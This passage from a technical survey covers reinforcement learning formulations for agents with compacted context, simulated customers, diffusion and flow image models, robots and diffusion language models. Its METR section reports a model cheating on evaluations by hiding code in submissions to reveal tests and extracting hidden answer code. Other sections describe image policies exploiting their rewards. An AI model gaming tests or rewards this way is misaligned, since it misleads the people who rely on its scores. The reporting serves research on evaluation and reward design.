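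Information is lost in either case. The shortened context may no longer determine the belief about the hidden state, and the best policy based on $c_k$ can be worse than the best policy based on $h_k$. The agent in the hallway is an extreme case, since its context keeps only the latest observation.

Shortening the history also changes the form of the training data. While the history only grows, each context is the beginning of the next one, so a whole episode fits into one sequence with the observations masked. Once the program removes or rewrites earlier text, the episode splits into several training sequences, or one for every step. An attempt with five summaries might produce six sequences, while another attempt at the same task produces one. If the program averages over sequences as though they were independent, the first attempt counts six times as much as the second.

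In a passage that Wolfe quotes, the developers of the model GLM-5.2 say they moved from group comparisons to PPO with a critic because compaction produced different numbers of sequences, of very different lengths, for the same prompt. A critic can estimate advantages for each sequence without matching it to others.

Fan and colleagues' agent keeps a one-line text summary of every earlier step but normally only the last four screenshots. Each step is a separate training sample. They also tested a shorter context that keeps two screenshots and drops the new screenshot after a successful tool call. This lowered the untrained agent's accuracy from 34.5% to 30.6%. They suspected that the agent could work with less information but had not been trained to do so. They then trained it with the shorter context, recording which images were dropped and dropping the same ones during the update.

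The trained agent scored 37.8% with the shorter context, compared with 33.0% for the untrained agent with four screenshots in the same round of tests. Input costs fell to 53%. Most of the gain in accuracy came from the 74 training tasks. On the other 235 tasks, the agents' scores differed by 0.8 points, which is within the noise, so the trained agent was about as accurate there with half the input.

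A second run with four screenshots shows that the shorter context didn't cause the improvement. This run reached 41.0% after 30 training steps and gained nearly twice as much on the training tasks as the shorter-context run had by then. It also wrote about four times as many tokens per task. Fan and colleagues had also set a target in advance of 15 points for how much more the shorter context should gain from training on the 13 tasks it had hurt most. The advantage peaked at 12.8 points, which they record as a failure.

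The rule for dropping screenshots relies on the tool's report of success, but a find-and-replace that changed nothing still counts as a success. In that case, the dropped screenshot would have been the only evidence that the document hadn't changed.

### Users simulated by a language model

The environment can also include a person. An airline customer may want a cheaper flight but mention a fixed return date only when asked. The customer's wishes are part of the hidden state, and the agent learns about them by talking to the customer. A question to the customer changes what happens next, so the agentic survey's assumption that plain text leaves the environment unchanged doesn't hold here.

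*MUA-RL* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to play the customer during training, because real customers are too slow and expensive for thousands of practice conversations. The policy could call tools that read and change a database, or send the customer a message. An episode contained at most 30 turns and 32,768 tokens. The loss mask excluded the customer's messages as well as the tool results. The reward was 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

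The training tasks were 115 retail and 50 airline problems from TAU1-Bench, a test of customer service agents. Before reinforcement learning, the models were trained with supervised fine-tuning on about 2,000 synthetic conversations. The table gives scores for Qwen3-32B on the later TAU2-Bench, where GPT-4.1 simulated the customer, and on the multi-turn tasks of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard.

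| Training | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Berkeley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2 | 23.5 | 24.8 | 19.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.2 | 31.1 | 19.3 | 26.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.6 | 41.0 | 28.1 | 19.3 |
| Both | 67.3 | 45.4 | 28.3 | 28.4 |

The gains are largest in retail and airline service, the two areas that the training covered. Telecom is a better test of whether the skill transfers, and the full method scored 3.5 points higher than the untrained model there. On the Berkeley tasks, reinforcement learning helped only after fine-tuning. The test used a different model as the customer, which is some evidence that the agent didn't just learn GPT-4o's habits, but it doesn't show how the agent would do with people.

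TAU1-Bench normally requires the agent to tell the customer certain facts, such as how many items are in stock. Zhao and colleagues dropped this requirement from the reward because it made correct tool use harder to learn. An agent could therefore earn the full reward by updating the database correctly without answering the customer's question.

### Three scores for the same attempts

The choice of what counts as success can matter more than any detail of training. For example, in June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks without training it. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Task length is the time a human would need, not the time the model runs, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains.

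GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would face. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
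|---|---|---|
| Failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not reported |

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about the horizon, which is why the interval in the second row is so wide. The figure in the last row is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks.

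In a training run, these treatments would be three different reward rules. A test suite that can't detect the exploit gives it a reward of 1, and the policy gradient then makes every token of the exploit more likely. A reward of 0 discourages the exploits that the developers detect. Excluding the attempts avoids both effects but removes most of the data from the tasks where the model cheats most.

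## An image generated by repeated denoising

Image generators based on diffusion or flow matching start from random noise and remove it over a fixed number of steps. In this section, $x$ stands for an image and $c$ for the prompt. To prepare the training data for a flow model, a program mixes each real image $x_0$ with noise $x_1$:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1.$$

The network $v_\theta(x_t,t,c)$ learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$, the direction from the image to the noise. To generate an image, a sampler draws pure noise at $t=1$ and moves against the predicted velocity in steps of size $\Delta$ until it reaches $t=0$:

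$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\, v_\theta(x_t,t,c).$$

Many images could have produced the same noisy mixture, so the network can only predict an average velocity, and one large step would produce a blurry image. Diffusion models mix in the noise on a different schedule and usually add a little fresh noise at each step.

### Each denoising step as an action

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) treats each step of a diffusion model as an action and calls the resulting method denoising diffusion policy optimisation (DDPO).

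| | Text, token level | Image, DDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | the prompt | the prompt and random noise |
| State | the prompt and all tokens so far | the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image |
| Action | one token from a fixed list | the next, less noisy image |
| Policy | a softmax over the vocabulary | a Gaussian around the image that the network predicts |
| Transition | appends the token | replaces the image |
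| Horizon | a token limit | the number of sampler steps, 50 in DDPO |
| Reward | a score for the finished response | a score for the finished image |

The state is Markov even though it leaves out the earlier noisy images, because the network uses only the current image, the step number and the prompt. The sampler fixes the horizon, so every trajectory has the same length and the policy can't stop early or run long. Dividing the loss by the number of steps therefore has none of the side effects it has for text.

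Actions are now arrays of real numbers, and the policy gives them a probability density. If $\mu_\theta$ is the predicted next image and $\sigma_t$ the size of the added noise, the gradient for one step is

$$\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,c) = \frac{(x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta)^\top}{\sigma_t^2}\,\nabla_\theta\mu_\theta.$$

If the noise made one pixel brighter than predicted and the finished image scored above average, the update raises the predicted brightness of that pixel.

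The step-by-step formulation matters more for images than for text because a finished image, unlike a written response, doesn't determine the trajectory that produced it. Infinitely many sequences of noisy images could have led to it, and computing its probability would mean integrating over all of them. The probability of each denoising step, however, is easy to compute.

Black and colleagues compared DDPO with reward-weighted regression, which treats the whole image as one action. Reward-weighted regression trains on the model's own images with the pre-training loss, giving more weight to images with high rewards. One version keeps only images above a reward threshold, which makes it filtered fine-tuning. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, DDPO reached higher rewards for the same number of scored images on all three tasks, which rewarded small files, large files and attractive pictures. DDPO also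 drew fresh samples 256 images at a time, while the regression method drew 10,000. Sampling more often helped the regression method up to a point, but its rewards stayed below DDPO's.

### Adding randomness to a deterministic sampler

A flow model's sampler adds no noise after the start, so the same prompt and initial noise always give the same image. The policy in DDPO's formulation therefore cannot explore, and the importance ratio has no useful value because each action has probability one or zero.

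Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, solve this by replacing the sampler's ordinary differential equation with a stochastic one. The new equation adds noise at every moment and a correction that cancels the noise's effect on the overall distribution of images. If $p_t$ is the density of noisy images at time $t$, the deterministic flow changes it according to

$$\partial_t p_t = -\nabla\cdot(v\,p_t).$$

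A process with drift $f$ and noise of size $\sigma_t$ obeys

$$\partial_t p_t = -\nabla\cdot(f\,p_t) + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\,\nabla^2 p_t.$$

Since $\nabla^2 p_t = \nabla\cdot(p_t\nabla\log p_t)$, the two equations agree if $f = v + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2\nabla\log p_t$. Generation runs from $t=1$ down to $t=0$, and reversing time changes the sign of the correction. The gradient $\nabla\log p_t$ points towards more probable images. It needs no second network, because for this kind of mixing it equals $-(x_t+(1-t)v)/t$. The new step is

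$$x_{t-\Delta} = x_t - \Delta\Bigl[v_\theta + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{2t}\bigl(x_t+(1-t)v_\theta\bigr)\Bigr] + \sigma_t\sqrt{\Delta}\,\epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise.

A one-pixel image shows the cancellation. Let the real values have mean 0 and variance 1. Halfway through, at $t=0.5$, the noisy value has variance 0.5, which is its minimum, and the correct velocity is zero. With $\sigma_t=0.7$ and $\Delta=0.1$, adding noise alone would raise the variance to 0.549. The correction first shrinks the value by 4.9%, so the variance after the step is 0.501, and the distribution of pixel values has hardly changed even though individual pixels have moved.

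Each step is now a Gaussian with mean $\mu_\theta$, which is the right-hand side without $\epsilon$, and variance $\sigma_t^2\Delta$. The importance ratio for a step is therefore

$$r_t = \frac{p_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c)}{p_{\text{old}}(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c)} = \exp\left(\frac{\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_{\text{old}}\|^2-\|x_{t-\Delta}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2\sigma_t^2\Delta}\right).$$

If the old policy predicted 0.30 for the pixel, the sampler drew 0.50 and the new policy predicts 0.32, the ratio is 1.08. The KL divergence from the reference policy also has an exact formula:

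$$\mathrm{KL} = \frac{\Delta}{2}\left(\frac{\sigma_t(1-t)}{2t}+\frac1{\sigma_t}\right)^2\|v_\theta-v_{\text{ref}}\|^2.$$

The rest of the method is GRPO. The policy generates 24 images for a prompt, a scorer rates them, and every denoising step that produced an image receives that image's advantage relative to the group.

The noise has to be large enough for exploration. Liu and colleagues set $\sigma_t = a\sqrt{t/(1-t)}$. Rewards rose slowly at $a=0.1$ and faster as $a$ was increased to 0.7, but increasing it to 1.0 gave no further benefit. Noise beyond that level ruined the images, so the reward was zero and training failed.

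Shortening the horizon during training from 40 steps to 10 made training more than four times as fast and reached the same final reward. The ten-step images had drifting colours and blurred details, but comparing them within a group still showed which were better. A horizon of five steps brought no consistent gain.

Training therefore optimises a noisy ten-step sampler, while users get a 40-step one. The two have the same distribution only if the steps are very small and the velocity is the one that pre-training aims for. Reinforcement learning changes the velocity to increase reward, so the distributions are not guaranteed to match after training. The gains still appear in tests with 40 steps, which is evidence that the match remains close enough.

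### Results on images and video

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. GenEval tests the model with prompts such as "a photo of four giraffes", and a detector checks the number, colour and position of the objects. In the text-rendering task, the model must draw a sign with given words.

| Test | Before | After Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| GenEval, overall | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| Counting | 0.50 | 0.95 |
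| Position | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| Matching colours to objects | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Text rendering | 0.59 | 0.92 |

GPT-4o scored 0.84 on GenEval. The text score is one minus the share of characters that need changing, so 0.92 doesn't mean 92% of the signs were perfect.

The reward came from GenEval's own detector, so a policy that exploited the detector's errors would also have scored well. Other tests make it unlikely that this is the main explanation. On object types absent from training, the score rose from 0.64 to 0.90. When training used two to four objects, accuracy with five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. On a separate benchmark with different objects and relations, the score for positions in the picture plane rose from 0.28 to 0.54, although the score for textures fell slightly.

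Flow-GRPO also did better than DPO, reward-weighted regression and fine-tuning on the best image of each group. The online versions of these methods updated the model that generated their data only once every 40 steps, which may explain part of the gap.

*DanceGRPO* (Xue, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied nearly the same method to diffusion and flow models, with more than 10,000 prompts. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.4's score from HPS-v2.1, a model of human preferences, from 0.239 to 0.365, compared with 0.297 for DDPO. It raised the score of the flow model FLUX from 0.304 to 0.372.

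Training the video model HunyuanVideo with scores from a model called VideoAlign raised its visual quality score from 4.51 to 7.03 and its motion quality score from 1.37 to 3.85. The paper reports the motion gain as 181%, but a percentage means little on a learned scale without a natural zero. Better evidence comes from human artists, who preferred the trained models' outputs for images, video generated from text, and video generated from a starting image.

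DanceGRPO starts all the samples for a prompt from the same noise. With different starting noise, video training became unstable and the policy exploited the reward. The starting noise is part of the initial state, so the policy doesn't choose it. If one video scores well because its starting noise was favorable, the group average is a poor baseline for it. Sharing the noise gives the whole group the same initial state, as in text generation, so the samples differ only because of the policy's steps.

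### How images exploit their rewards

The rewards for images are of the same two kinds as those for text. PickScore and HPS-v2.1 are reward models of human preference. Text recognition and GenEval's detector are closer to answer checkers, although they too rely on networks that can be wrong. Some rewards give partial credit. An image with five giraffes when the prompt asked for four earns 0.75 for counting, so even a group without a correct image can provide a learning signal.

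Black and colleagues found two clear cases of the policy exploiting its reward. When they rewarded images that compress badly, the policy eventually produced pure noise. In another experiment, a vision-language model described each image, and the reward measured how well the description matched a prompt for a given number of animals. The policy learned to write the requested number in the image. One image showed eight turtles under the words "sixx ttutttas".

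Preference scorers lead to subtler failures. When Xue, Wu and colleagues trained FLUX on HPS-v2.1 alone, it produced unnatural, "oily" pictures, and its GenEval score fell from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding the CLIP score, which measures how well an image fits its prompt, raised GenEval to 0.687 but resulted in a lower HPS score. The older Stable Diffusion model improved on GenEval even with HPS alone, so a scorer's effect can depend on the model being trained.

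The two scorers have different scales, so DanceGRPO converts each one's scores into group advantages before adding them. If one score typically varied by 0.02 within a group and the other by 1, adding the raw scores would make the first almost irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a KL penalty prevents exploitation. DeQA in the table is a separate measure of image quality, on which the model scored 4.07 before training.

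| Reward | Task score without KL | Task score with KL | DeQA without KL | DeQA with KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Text rendering | 0.93 | 0.92 | 3.66 | 4.06 |
| PickScore | 23.41 | 23.31 | 4.16 | 4.22 |

With the first two rewards, the penalty preserved image quality and barely lowered the final score, though training took longer. With PickScore, training without the penalty also preserved quality, but the images converged on one style, and different starting noise produced nearly identical results.

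Xue, Wu and colleagues left the penalty out because it made little difference to performance in their experiments. They mostly trained on preference scores, where Liu and colleagues also saw no loss of quality, but an average score would not show a loss of variety.

Another defence is to change the reward during training. Black and colleagues describe earlier work by Fan and Lee, in which the reward came from a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. If the policy produces images with a flaw that the discriminator doesn't detect, training the discriminator further on those images can remove the advantage. The policy gradient remains valid as long as the discriminator stays fixed during each update. However, this reward favours resemblance to the real images, so it doesn't by itself train a model to generate the right number of giraffes.

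### Credit for early and late steps

*Principled RL for Flow Matching Emerges from the Chunk-level Policy Optimization* (2025) points out that GRPO gives an image the same advantage at every step. But the steps don't contribute equally to training. In DanceGRPO's tests, the first 30% of the steps, counted from pure noise, produced a disproportionate share of the gains, although training on these steps alone was worse than training on all of them.

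With Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, equal advantages also give the late steps a large influence on the update. From the formulas above, the typical size of the log-probability gradient with respect to the velocity is proportional to $\sqrt{(1-t)/t}$, so it is nine times as large at $t=0.1$ as at $t=0.9$. The late steps add the least noise to the image, so they affect its reward least, but they contribute some of the largest random terms to the gradient.

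Tree-shaped sampling can give early and late denoising steps separate credit. Suppose two branches start from the same noise, and after three of ten steps each splits into four images. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.75 in branch A, and 0.75, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 in branch B. The branch averages are 0.875 and 0.5, and the overall average is 0.6875. The first three steps get credit equal to the branch average minus the overall average, and the last seven get credit equal to the image's reward minus the branch average.

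| Image | Single advantage | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, reward 1 | +0.31 | +0.19 | +0.13 |
| A, reward 0.75 | +0.06 | +0.19 | −0.13 |
| B, reward 0.75 | +0.06 | −0.19 | +0.25 |

These values are not divided by the standard deviation. GRPO gives the same advantage to the two images with a reward of 0.75, although one had a good start and a poor finish and the other the reverse. The tree also takes fewer denoising steps, 62 instead of 80, because the images in a branch share their first three.

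BranchGRPO samples in this way. In results collected in *V-GRPO* (Wang, Mao and Yeung-Levy, 2026), it needed 13.68 network evaluations per image on FLUX, compared with 25 for DanceGRPO. Its basic version scored higher than DanceGRPO on two preference measures and slightly lower on two others. A version that prunes the tree by depth scored higher on all four.

Another approach is to score the unfinished image. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) also addresses how to credit individual steps. At any step, the network's velocity gives an estimate of the finished image, $\hat x_0 = x_t - t\,v_\theta$. A reward model can rate this estimate, and the change in the rating between steps can serve as the step's credit. Early estimates are blurry, and a reward model trained on finished images may misjudge them. A step-wise reward model trained on noisy images would avoid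 this problem, but developers would need labels for images that people can hardly make out.

### Treating the whole image as one action

Two methods from 2026 give up the steps and return to the formulation of reward-weighted regression, in which the prompt is the state and the finished image is the action. The exact probability of an image is still too hard to compute, so they use the pre-training loss in its place. They take a finished image $x_0$, mix in fresh noise $x_1$ and measure the error of the predicted velocity:

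$$\ell_\theta(x_0) = \mathbb E_{t,\,x_1}\bigl[w(t)\,\|v_\theta(x_t,t,c)-(x_1-x_0)\|^2\bigr].$$

Up to a constant, $-\ell_\theta$ is a lower bound on the log-probability of the image when the weight $w(t)$ is suitable. Using this bound in place of the log-probability makes the importance ratio $\exp(\ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_\theta)$. Training lowers the error on images with a positive advantage and raises it on images with a negative advantage.

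*Advantage Weighted Matching* (Xue, Ge et al., 2026) explains why this could learn faster than DDPO. It proves that maximising the probability of a denoising step amounts to the pre-training task with a noisy target, where the network has to match the slightly less noisy image instead of the clean one. The two targets have the same average, but the noisy one varies more. For the one-pixel image at $t=0.5$, the paper's formula gives a variance of 2 for the clean target and 5.2 for the noisy one with a step size of $\Delta=0.1$. Halving the step size raises the noisy target's variance to 10.1. In pre-training experiments on two small image datasets, noisy targets also slowed learning.

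AWM trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium much faster than Flow-GRPO did. It reached a text-rendering score of 0.92 in 22 GPU hours, while the paper's Flow-GRPO run took 416 to reach 0.89. It reached a PickScore of 23.11 in 28 GPU hours, while Flow-GRPO took 956 to reach 23.01. On FLUX, AWM matched Flow-GRPO's scores with 7 to 9 times less computation. On GenEval, it reached 0.985, above Flow-GRPO's 0.95. The GenEval speed-up is 16.5 times in the paper's main table but 8 times in the caption of its opening figure.

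The change of objective may not account for all of this, because AWM also used a different sampler, 14 steps, one update per batch and a reference policy that followed the trained one. These comparisons score the models on the rewards used to train them, so they are better evidence of speed than of image quality.

Wang and colleagues found that a simple version of the same idea was unstable. The error $\ell_\theta$ varies greatly with the noise level $t$, so an image could seem improbable just because of the $t$ sampled for it. Their method, V-GRPO, uses the same noise levels and noise for every image in a group, spreads the levels evenly and rescales the errors. The variation of $\ell_\theta$ within a group, relative to its average, fell from 0.170 to 0.038. On FLUX, training became unstable again without either the shared noise levels and noise or the even spread.

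They trained one model on five rewards in turn and compared it with three Flow-GRPO models, each trained for one purpose.

| Model | Gradient steps | GenEval | Text rendering | PickScore | HPS-v2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | none | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.2234 | 0.279 |
| Flow-GRPO for GenEval | over 5,000 | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.2251 | 0.274 |
| Flow-GRPO for text | 2,000 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.2241 | 0.280 |
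| Flow-GRPO for PickScore | 4,000 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.2350 | 0.316 |
| V-GRPO for all | 580 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.2350 | 0.341 |

V-GRPO comes close to each specialist model on the metric that model was trained for, with far fewer gradient steps. The table also shows that training on a narrow reward can lower other scores, since training for PickScore lowered the GenEval score. The paper's advertised speed-ups of two and three times are over the newer methods MixGRPO and DiffusionNFT, not Flow-GRPO. MixGRPO keeps the step-by-step process but adds noise only in some steps, while DiffusionNFT, like V-GRPO, builds on the pre-training loss.

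These methods work with any sampler, including a deterministic one. Xue, Ge and colleagues found similar rewards with and without noise during sampling. Flow-GRPO, by contrast, needs noise at every step because its formulation is different. DDPO counts the initial noise as part of the state, so a deterministic sampler leaves only one possible action in each state. When the whole image is the action, the policy uses the initial noise to draw that action, so different noise gives different images to compare.

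Treating the whole image as one action means that its probability can only be approximated and that there are no intermediate states to assign credit to. The choice between one action and many made little difference for short text responses, but for images it determines which probabilities a program can compute. The single-action version, though approximate, currently appears to be faster.

### A denoising process inside each step of a robot

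Some robot policies generate their movements by denoising. The policy observes the scene $s_k$, starts from random noise and turns it into a motor command $a_k$ over $T$ steps. The robot then moves and observes a new scene, and the process starts again. The probability of a trajectory has a product inside a product:

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \rho_0(s_0)\prod_{k=0}^{K-1}\Bigl[p(x_{k,T})\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi_\theta(x_{k,t-1}\mid x_{k,t},s_k)\Bigr]P(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k), \qquad a_k = x_{k,0}.$$

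As with search results in a text, the factors that don't come from the policy drop out of the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb E\Bigl[\sum_{k}A_k\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{k,t-1}\mid x_{k,t},s_k)\Bigr].$$

With 50 movements and 10 denoising steps per movement, the horizon is 500 steps, but the world changes only 50 times. A denoising step is like a token within an agent's turn, so discounting should apply once per movement, and all 10 denoising steps of a movement share the advantage $A_k$.

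The single-action view also applies here. *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two methods that avoid computing the exact probability of a command. FPO computes the importance ratio from the flow-matching loss, as V-GRPO does for images. PolicyFlow approximates how much the flow stretches or compresses the space around a sample, which determines the probability density at the end. According to Wang and colleagues, FPO's approach had shown promise on standard reinforcement learning benchmarks when it still did poorly on images.

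The survey's general recipe for GRPO samples a group of commands from the same state and scores each one. A simulator can return to that state for every sample, but a physical robot usually can't, because its first attempt moves the objects. The score of a command also depends on the movements that follow it, whereas a scorer can rate a finished image without any further action.

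## Text generated by unmasking, and text and images in one trajectory

Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model instead starts with a response made entirely of mask tokens, which stand for blanks. At each step, the network predicts a token for every blank, and the sampling program keeps some of the predictions and leaves the other positions masked. The program can fill several positions at once and in any order.

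| Part | Diffusion language model |
|---|---|
| State | the prompt, the step number and the partly masked sequence |
| Action | which blanks to fill, and a token for each |
| Transition | writes in the chosen tokens |
| Horizon | the number of unmasking steps |
| Reward | a score for the finished response |

A response with 256 positions takes 256 steps if the program fills one position at a time, and 64 if it fills four. The developer sets the number of steps in advance, as with images, so the policy can't lengthen the episode.

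The sampler determines whether choosing which positions to unmask is part of the policy. If a fixed rule picks them at random, its probabilities don't depend on $\theta$ and drop out of the gradient, like those of a search engine. If a trained module picks them, its probabilities stay in the gradient.

### Many paths to one response

Suppose a response has two positions. When both are blank, the network assigns "a" and "b" a probability of 0.5 each in both positions. If the first position is filled with "a", the network assigns "b" a probability of 0.9 in the second. If instead the second is filled with "b", it assigns "a" a probability of 0.7 in the first.

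The program produces "ab" with probability $0.5\times0.9=0.45$ if it fills the first position first, and with probability 0.35 if it fills the second first. If it picks the order at random, the probability is 0.40. If it fills both positions in one step, neither choice can depend on the other, and the probability is 0.25.

In general, the probability of a response is a sum over all the paths $\tau$ that end in it:

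$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_{\tau\to y}p_\theta(\tau\mid x).$$

Even ten positions filled one at a time have 3.6 million possible orders, so the importance ratio for a response-level update can't be computed exactly. A token-level update needs the probability of each token given only the tokens to its left, but the model didn't generate its tokens that way.

An early method, diffu-GRPO, used a mean-field approximation, which computes each token's probability with the whole response blank. In the example, this gives "ab" a probability of 0.25, which is correct only if the program fills both positions in one step.

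### A bound in place of the probability

Ou, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective*, treat the whole response as one action and replace its log-probability with a lower bound. To estimate the bound, the program takes a finished response of $L$ tokens, masks a random number $l$ of them to get $y_l$, and measures how well the network predicts the hidden tokens:

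$$\mathcal L_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb E_{l,\,y_l}\Bigl[\frac Ll\sum_{i\ \text{masked}}\log p_\theta(y^i\mid y_l,x)\Bigr]\le\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

In the example, the exact value is the logarithm of 0.40, the average of 0.45 and 0.35. The bound is the average of the logarithms of 0.45 and 0.35, which corresponds to a probability of 0.397. The bound would be exact if both orders gave the same probability.

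Raising the bound for a good response guarantees a higher minimum probability, but lowering it for a bad response doesn't guarantee that the response becomes less likely. The method therefore relies on the bound being tight, which Ou and colleagues say earlier experiments support. The bound also assumes a random unmasking order, so it describes a slightly different policy if the program fills in the most confident predictions first.

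Their method, ESPO, uses the importance ratio

$$\rho(y)=\exp\Bigl(\tfrac1L\bigl[\mathcal L_\theta(y\mid x)-\mathcal L_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)\bigr]\Bigr).$$

As in GSPO, dividing by $L$ keeps the ratio from becoming extreme for long responses. A common estimator of the KL penalty can also become extreme because it contains an exponential, so ESPO instead uses half the squared difference between the bounds of the policy and the reference policy.

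An experiment on Sudoku puzzles treated either each token or the whole response as an action, and tested each choice with the mean-field approximation and with the bound. The mean-field versions barely learned. When the bound was split into one contribution per token, learning worked at first and then collapsed, while the bound for the whole response gave fast, stable learning. Ou and colleagues argue that only the sum of the contributions is a valid bound, and that a single token's contribution isn't a probability.

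That is true, but it may not explain the collapse. Apart from the KL penalty, the two versions have the same gradient on the first update after sampling, when every ratio is 1. They differ only in later updates, and ESPO makes eight per batch. Noise in single-token ratios could therefore be the cause, as it was for mixture-of-experts models.

### Scores on mathematics and puzzles

Ou and colleagues trained LLaDA (8 billion parameters) and Dream (7 billion) separately on each task. The table gives accuracy averaged over response lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens. The other baseline, wd1, also uses a mean-field approximation.

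| Model and training | GSM8K | MATH | Countdown | Sudoku |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA | 75.9 | 37.0 | 18.7 | 15.7 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 78.0 | 37.7 | 33.9 | 22.2 |
| with wd1 | 80.1 | 36.9 | 48.3 | 23.1 |
| with ESPO | 82.0 | 39.5 | 81.0 | 86.0 |
| Dream | 79.3 | 44.0 | 11.2 | 8.5 |
| with diffu-GRPO | 80.2 | 45.1 | 30.8 | 61.7 |
| with wd1 | 80.5 | 45.8 | 36.3 | 33.0 |
| with ESPO | 81.3 | 46.0 | 66.8 | 71.8 |

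ESPO's gains on the two puzzles are large, although diffu-GRPO came within about 10 points of it on Sudoku with Dream. On mathematics, Dream's results with ESPO and wd1 are nearly equal. On programming, ESPO raised LLaDA's average from 37.8% to 40.1% on HumanEval and from 37.8% to 45.4% on MBPP, while both baselines fell slightly below the untrained model.

Ou and colleagues attribute the puzzle results to the fact that the whole response must be consistent. A mean-field approximation is especially poor for such puzzles, because the right number for one Sudoku cell depends on the others.

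### Keeping the steps

The policy gradient can use the probability of the path that the program took, which is a product over steps, instead of the probability of the response. DDPO does this for images. *dFlowGRPO* (Wan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to discrete flow models, a family that includes masked diffusion. A discrete flow model can also start from random tokens, and a position may change several times before generation ends.

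The state is the prompt, the step number and the current sequence, and the action is the next sequence. Within a step, the positions change independently of one another, so the probability of the step is a product over positions. For a masked model, the importance ratio of step $k$ includes only the blanks filled in that step:

$$r_k=\prod_{i\ \text{newly filled}}\frac{p_\theta(y^i\mid \text{sequence at step }k)}{p_{\text{old}}(y^i\mid \text{sequence at step }k)}.$$

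This is exact, and Wan and colleagues credit earlier work with deriving it for masked language models. Other discrete flow models need an estimate. For each position, the sampler draws a guess at the final token, and fixed transition rates determine the chance of each possible change. Several guesses could have led to the same change, so its probability is an average over guesses. Drawing 24 guesses takes no extra network evaluations. With one guess, the estimated ratio doesn't depend on which change occurred. Training with one guess took 4,100 updates to reach about the same score as training with 24 guesses reached in 2,300.

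dFlowGRPO also takes the geometric mean of the ratio over all positions. Like GSPO, it therefore gives up the exact correction in return for stability.

The experiments trained FUDOKI, a model that generates both text and images from discrete tokens. Its GenEval score rose from 61% to 93% without classifier-free guidance, a technique that strengthens the prompt's effect by running the network both with and without the prompt. This overstates the gain somewhat, because the model scored 77% with guidance before this training. On science questions about images, accuracy rose from 75.1% to 81.1% when a language model helped extract the answers, and from 54.1% to 59.1% with exact matching alone. Two mean-field methods collapsed when trained on PickScore.

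The two papers use different models and tasks, so comparing their scores can't establish which formulation is better. The amount of computation is easier to compare. FUDOKI's training used eight denoising steps, few enough to evaluate every one, while ESPO's programming runs used 256. By Ou and colleagues' formula, each ESPO update needs the equivalent of four forward and backward passes per response, whereas an update that evaluated every step would need 256.

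### A written plan followed by an image

Some models write about an image before generating it. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained Janus-Pro-7B to do this in *T2I-R1*. When the prompt asks for the flower grown in the country where Amsterdam is located, the policy first reasons that the flower is a tulip and describes the picture. The program then inserts a marker that starts the image, and the policy generates image tokens one by one, each representing a patch of the image. The marker is part of the transition because the policy didn't sample it.

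Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, use a flow model for the image instead. Their policy, Bagel, writes text $y$ for the prompt $c$ and then denoises an image. The state is first the prompt and the tokens so far, and later the prompt, the finished text, the time and the current noisy image. The joint probability is

$$p_\theta(\tau)=\rho_0(c)\prod_k\pi_\theta(y_k\mid c,y_{<k})\;\,p(x_1)\prod_t\pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c,y).$$

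For T2I-R1, the second product runs over image tokens. The only reward is the score $R$ of the finished image, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb E\Bigl[(R-b)\Bigl(\sum_k\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_k\mid c,y_{<k})+\sum_t\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(x_{t-\Delta}\mid x_t,c,y)\Bigr)\Bigr].$$

Both sums have the same weight because the text affects the reward through the image. Without the first sum, the policy would learn to draw better from its existing plans but not to write better plans, and without the second it would learn only to write plans that suit its existing way of drawing.

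### When one part has far more actions

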